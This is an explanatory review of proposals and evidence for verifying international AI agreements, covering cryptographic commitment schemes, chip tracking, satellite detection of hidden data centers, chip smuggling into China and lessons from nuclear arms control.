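To decide whether a computation broke the rules, the Verifier needs to examine code and data that the Prover wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues address this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a hash, as in Shavit's design, which the Prover hands over before revealing the data. The Verifier cannot reconstruct the data from it but can tell if the Prover later presents something different. Their scheme works as follows:

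1. **Both sides inspect two data centers.** One belongs to the Prover. The other, preferably in a neutral country, exists to run the checks. Inspectors confirm what equipment each contains, and cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering.

2. **They secure the boundaries.** Equipment at the edge of each data center records or encrypts whatever goes in and out, so that neither side can secretly remove usable data.

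3. **The Prover trains or runs its models.** The hardware generates commitments to the code and data involved and sends them to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the full records.

4. **The Prover sends its records to the neutral data center.** They travel in encrypted form. Computers there recalculate the hashes and compare them with the earlier commitments.

5. **The Verifier's tests run on the records.** A test might check how much computation went into a model or look for forbidden training data. Both sides review the software in advance, but the Verifier can hide the detailed content of its tests so that the Prover cannot prepare for them.

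6. **Only the results come out.** Both sides learn whether the Prover passed, and the neutral data center deletes the records.

The scheme has two versions, which differ in how the hardware produces the commitments in step 3. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides data even from the machine's operator. The chip also signs a statement of which code it is running, using a secret key built into its hardware. This version could start soon because the H100 and later Nvidia chips already have the feature. But a state that extracted the key could forge the statements, and Nvidia did not design the H100's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The cameras and sensors in step 1 are meant to make such attacks hard to hide.

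The other version uses off-chip network devices to record the traffic between pods and commit to it. It can cover older chips, and the Verifier does not have to trust the chips. But nobody had built such a system when the report appeared, and its cost at scale was unknown. A Prover might also smuggle data out in digits that look like rounding errors. Running both versions together would force a cheater to defeat two separate systems.

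Another difficulty is that if the Verifier checks a training run only after it ends, the Prover may already have the forbidden model. Wasil and colleagues wanted a warning before the cheater gained an advantage. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting the finished model with keys from both sides, so that the Prover cannot use it until it passes the check. The Prover could also submit its training plan for approval before receiving permission to use the hardware.

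Two limitations are harder to fix. Each government would send some of its most sensitive information to the neutral data center, and the authors know of no public, robust solution to the resulting security problems. Each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy the computers there in an emergency. The scheme also can't, by itself, verify computations in which a model uses the internet, because the model can move data in and out. That excludes much of what AI agents do. In April 2026 the lead author still argued that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies (Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*).

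### What remains for undeclared sites

None of this equipment would be present in a hidden data center. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that when a state opens its computer systems to inspection, the main difficulty is showing that no secret parallel system exists. They rely mainly on unilateral methods and chip accounting for undeclared sites.

The scheme would still make a hidden project more expensive. Chips under continuous monitoring cannot easily do secret work, so the project would need its own chips. Secure boundaries would also make it harder to copy an advanced model out of a declared site and develop it further in secret. Without such a copy, the project would have to train a model from scratch or start from one with public weights.

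One of the report's proposals could make hidden sites harder to find. Militaries may refuse to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest, in an idea they call highly speculative, putting some of them in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner could then move it to a secret location while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. If states adopted this, an analyst who found an unlisted cluster of chips could no longer assume it was a violation, because it might be an approved container.

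Under the pessimistic assumptions, the Verifier can respond to distributed training at declared sites by monitoring small data centers as well as large ones, but for hidden sites it can only look harder and keep a more complete count. Harack and colleagues advise states to start tracking AI chips now, even if each state keeps its records private until an agreement calls for them.

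## Other studies and later evidence on hidden data centers, 2024 to 2026

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask much the same question as the two surveys, but assume that governments badly want an agreement to work. In that case, they argue, physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections could start immediately, while most of the other methods in the study need years of research first.

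Scher and Thiergart advise governments to focus on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. A state could combine several secret sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, for one large run. Governments would first locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, then monitor those and all new ones.

Mauricio Baker and four co-authors interviewed 18 experts for the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They distinguish checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work, whether at known data centers or on hidden chips. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to be enough on its own once fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

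| Layer | What the Verifier would rely on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Records that the chips produce of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, compared with the declared work | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
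| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers, perhaps better lie detection | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and his co-authors intend all six layers to help with hidden chips too, but the last three are best suited to a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the effectiveness of those three as unclear. They are also the quickest to set up, since a whistleblower program needs no new technology. A state can probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The report treats satellite images as a less robust supplement, outside the six layers.

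### What satellites can find

Epoch AI has compiled a catalog of large AI data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the catalog covers sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, so this figure isn't a detection rate. It could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they use as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

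They also consider how small a data center can be before a satellite analyst overlooks it. The most distinctive feature is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that rates chips by their speed relative to an H100, could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. It would still need cooling towers or large chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Smaller data centers have more ordinary equipment:

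| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Sites needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 290 |

The figures in the last column are based on 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, as in the earlier energy example, and on Harack and colleagues' assumption that splitting a run across sites loses almost no efficiency. If so, a state could stay below 10 MW per site by using a few dozen buildings.

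The 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that disguises its data center could hide a larger one. The two researchers conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

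Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so an investigator with access to utility records would have a manageable list. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily day and night. A 0.1 MW data center would look like one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

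*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a data center on the seabed and train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data center would need 150 to 200 MW, which undersea cables can easily carry, and seawater would cool it. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed.

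Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians often fix such problems by unplugging a connector or cleaning a fiber, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. The state would need many spare chips and connections, and the run would still take longer.

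Satellites would rarely detect the heat of a working capsule outside shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues think satellites would be most useful during construction and maintenance, when the project would need large shipyards and specialized ships. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and they carry transponders that analysts can follow. The researchers conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise its data center as an industrial building. A state could also finish construction before it signed an agreement, although analysts could search older images if they later became suspicious.

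### How much computing a state could hide

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, a more optimistic view than that of the RAND report or Harack and colleagues. Small sites are also harder to detect this way, because they employ fewer people who might talk. None of these studies estimates the probability that someone would reveal a covert project.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing a state could hide. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. The group assumed that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement and that the United States also carries out its part competently. A reader's comment below *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that,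 with 80% confidence, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That many chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in 19 days, which is about the size of the largest run in the earlier energy example. A reply to the comment notes that the median does not account for the chance of detection. American intelligence might still find the project after the chips had disappeared, and evidence short of "unambiguous" might be enough to prompt an inspection. The interval therefore describes the size of a possible hidden project but not the chance that it would stay hidden.

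The group believes that a covert project would progress slowly. In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a contributor to the scenario reports that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitored data centers would have about 65 times as much computing power. Under the plan, they would improve mainly by adding chips, because a covert project might copy a new algorithm but could not copy chips.

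The same commenter asked what would stop the covert project from inventing the algorithms itself. The objection is serious because most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. At the median estimate, a hidden project could do that much computation in two days, although it would also need computing for experiments. An agreement could try to restrict research as well as chips, but research is harder to count than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check restrictions on research, including a group aimed at covert projects.

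The forecasters had differing intuitions about covert projects. In *Additional research for Plan A*, they say that they remain substantially uncertain and that more work could improve the estimate considerably. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts about 99% of AI computing in large data centers that states could declare. Epoch AI's catalog covers 15%, so outsiders would have to take much of such a declaration on trust until inspectors arrived.

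### Inspections and the problem of access

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate nuclear programs, and describes three in detail. Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without any government's permission. Voluntary reports by AI developers get a medium feasibility rating. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center get a low rating for now, because no international body has the authority to demand them.

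The database is the only one of the three that could reveal something a state had left out of its declarations. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts check the entries and compare them with what governments report and what inspectors find. Krawec suggests that an AI version include hardware shipping data, which could help investigators track missing chips. A secret government project would try to leave few public traces, so the database would be most useful for deciding where to look further.

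Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, want inspectors to have much greater access. They argue that the United States and China could each admit auditors to its major AI companies, without needing futuristic technology. The auditors would question employees and examine hardware and research projects. They compare hiding an unapproved training run from these auditors to taking off from a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. This seems plausible inside the companies, but a military project with its own staff and chips could operate outside them. The auditors would learn of it only if it borrowed people, equipment or models from a company they watched.

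Governments have also been reluctant to allow even much more limited access than this. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they could also have been used for spying. The two countries still disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

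Daley takes three warnings from arms control. The first is that transparency trades off against security. The second is that better analysis worsens this tradeoff, because an AI system could infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's military capacity from data that look harmless. The third is that governments decide politically how much uncertainty they will accept. Daley's main point is that these problems aggravate one another. A state that fears spying restricts access, opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

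Opponents of a nuclear test ban emphasized that a cheater might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be for a cheater, and supporters of the ban emphasized its difficulty and the risk of discovery. Opponents of an AI agreement could use hidden data centers in the same way. No study can rule out a hidden data center, so opponents can always cite the possibility, even if building and operating one would be very difficult.

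Daley recommends that governments jointly test how large a violation their verification methods can detect, how quickly they can detect it, and what secrets they reveal. Scientists spent two decades on such work before its results were used in the nuclear test-ban treaty, and the equivalent work for AI would have to go much faster. Daley says detection must also be fast, because a discovery made after the violating state has copied the model still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

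### Smuggled chips and new hardware

American export controls test how well governments can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these. Under the assumptions of the energy example, even 290,000 would be enough to train GPT-6 Astra in 100 days.

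Many of the smuggling methods were simple. In reports collected by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), sellers used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100 chips. Trade records reveal only a small part of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. Chinese universities and research institutions in the same investigation paid about $30,000 per restricted chip, and at that price the shipments would have contained only about 440 chips.

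An agreement might do better than export controls, because manufacturers and both governments would have to open their records, and China could declare the smuggled chips. But China could also declare most of them and hide the rest, and American records would be a poor check on the total. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments reliably tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. The smuggling estimates suggest this first search would be difficult.

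Chips that report their location could help detect later movements. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which several servers send a chip a message and time its reply. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the device is at most 100 kilometers from the server. The chip uses a private key to prove its identity. If a state extracts the key, it can move the chip elsewhere and leave a small device at the declared site to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips will need better protection against tampering before a Verifier can rely on the method.

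Hardware for declared sites has advanced more clearly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by the Oxford group, specifies a device for the network cables at the edge of a data center. The device copies the traffic with passive optical splitters, so the Prover and the Verifier do not have to trust the same processor. It also removes signals that a cheater might hide in the timing of messages. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration version in a few months. Harack considers confidential computing suitable mainly for commercial work and would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

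### Harack's case and the strongest doubt

In April 2026 Harack answered doubts about AI verification by arguing that it is possible but not trivial. OpenMined, a nonprofit, had recently run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the organizations inspected a program together and ran it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks developers and regulators could use this approach widely now, while a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The approach partly answers Daley's concern about spying, because both sides can examine a program line by line and make sure it retains nothing unnecessary, which they cannot do with a human inspector. The article deals only with proving what known computers have done.

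The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American national-security think tank, argues that China would join an agreement intending to cheat. It predicts that American companies would mostly comply because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organizations did not comply. It compares the cheating it expects from China with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during Cold War arms control. It also argues that governments cannot count and cap AI like a class of weapons because AI is a general-purpose capability.

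The second objection matters less for a limit on training, because inspectors would count chips. The first is hard to answer for hidden data centers. An American engineer who discovered one could go to Congress, a court or a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by reporting it. Giving both countries the same inspection rights would not remove this difference.

The think tank also says that China wants a slowdown because it is behind. *Introducing Plan A* says the same but concludes that China might keep an agreement, since an enforced tie would be better for it than losing. That conclusion is more convincing if a hidden project with about 1% of the world's chips would need a decade to catch up. If better algorithms could cut that to a year or two, China would have much more to gain by cheating, and so would the United States.
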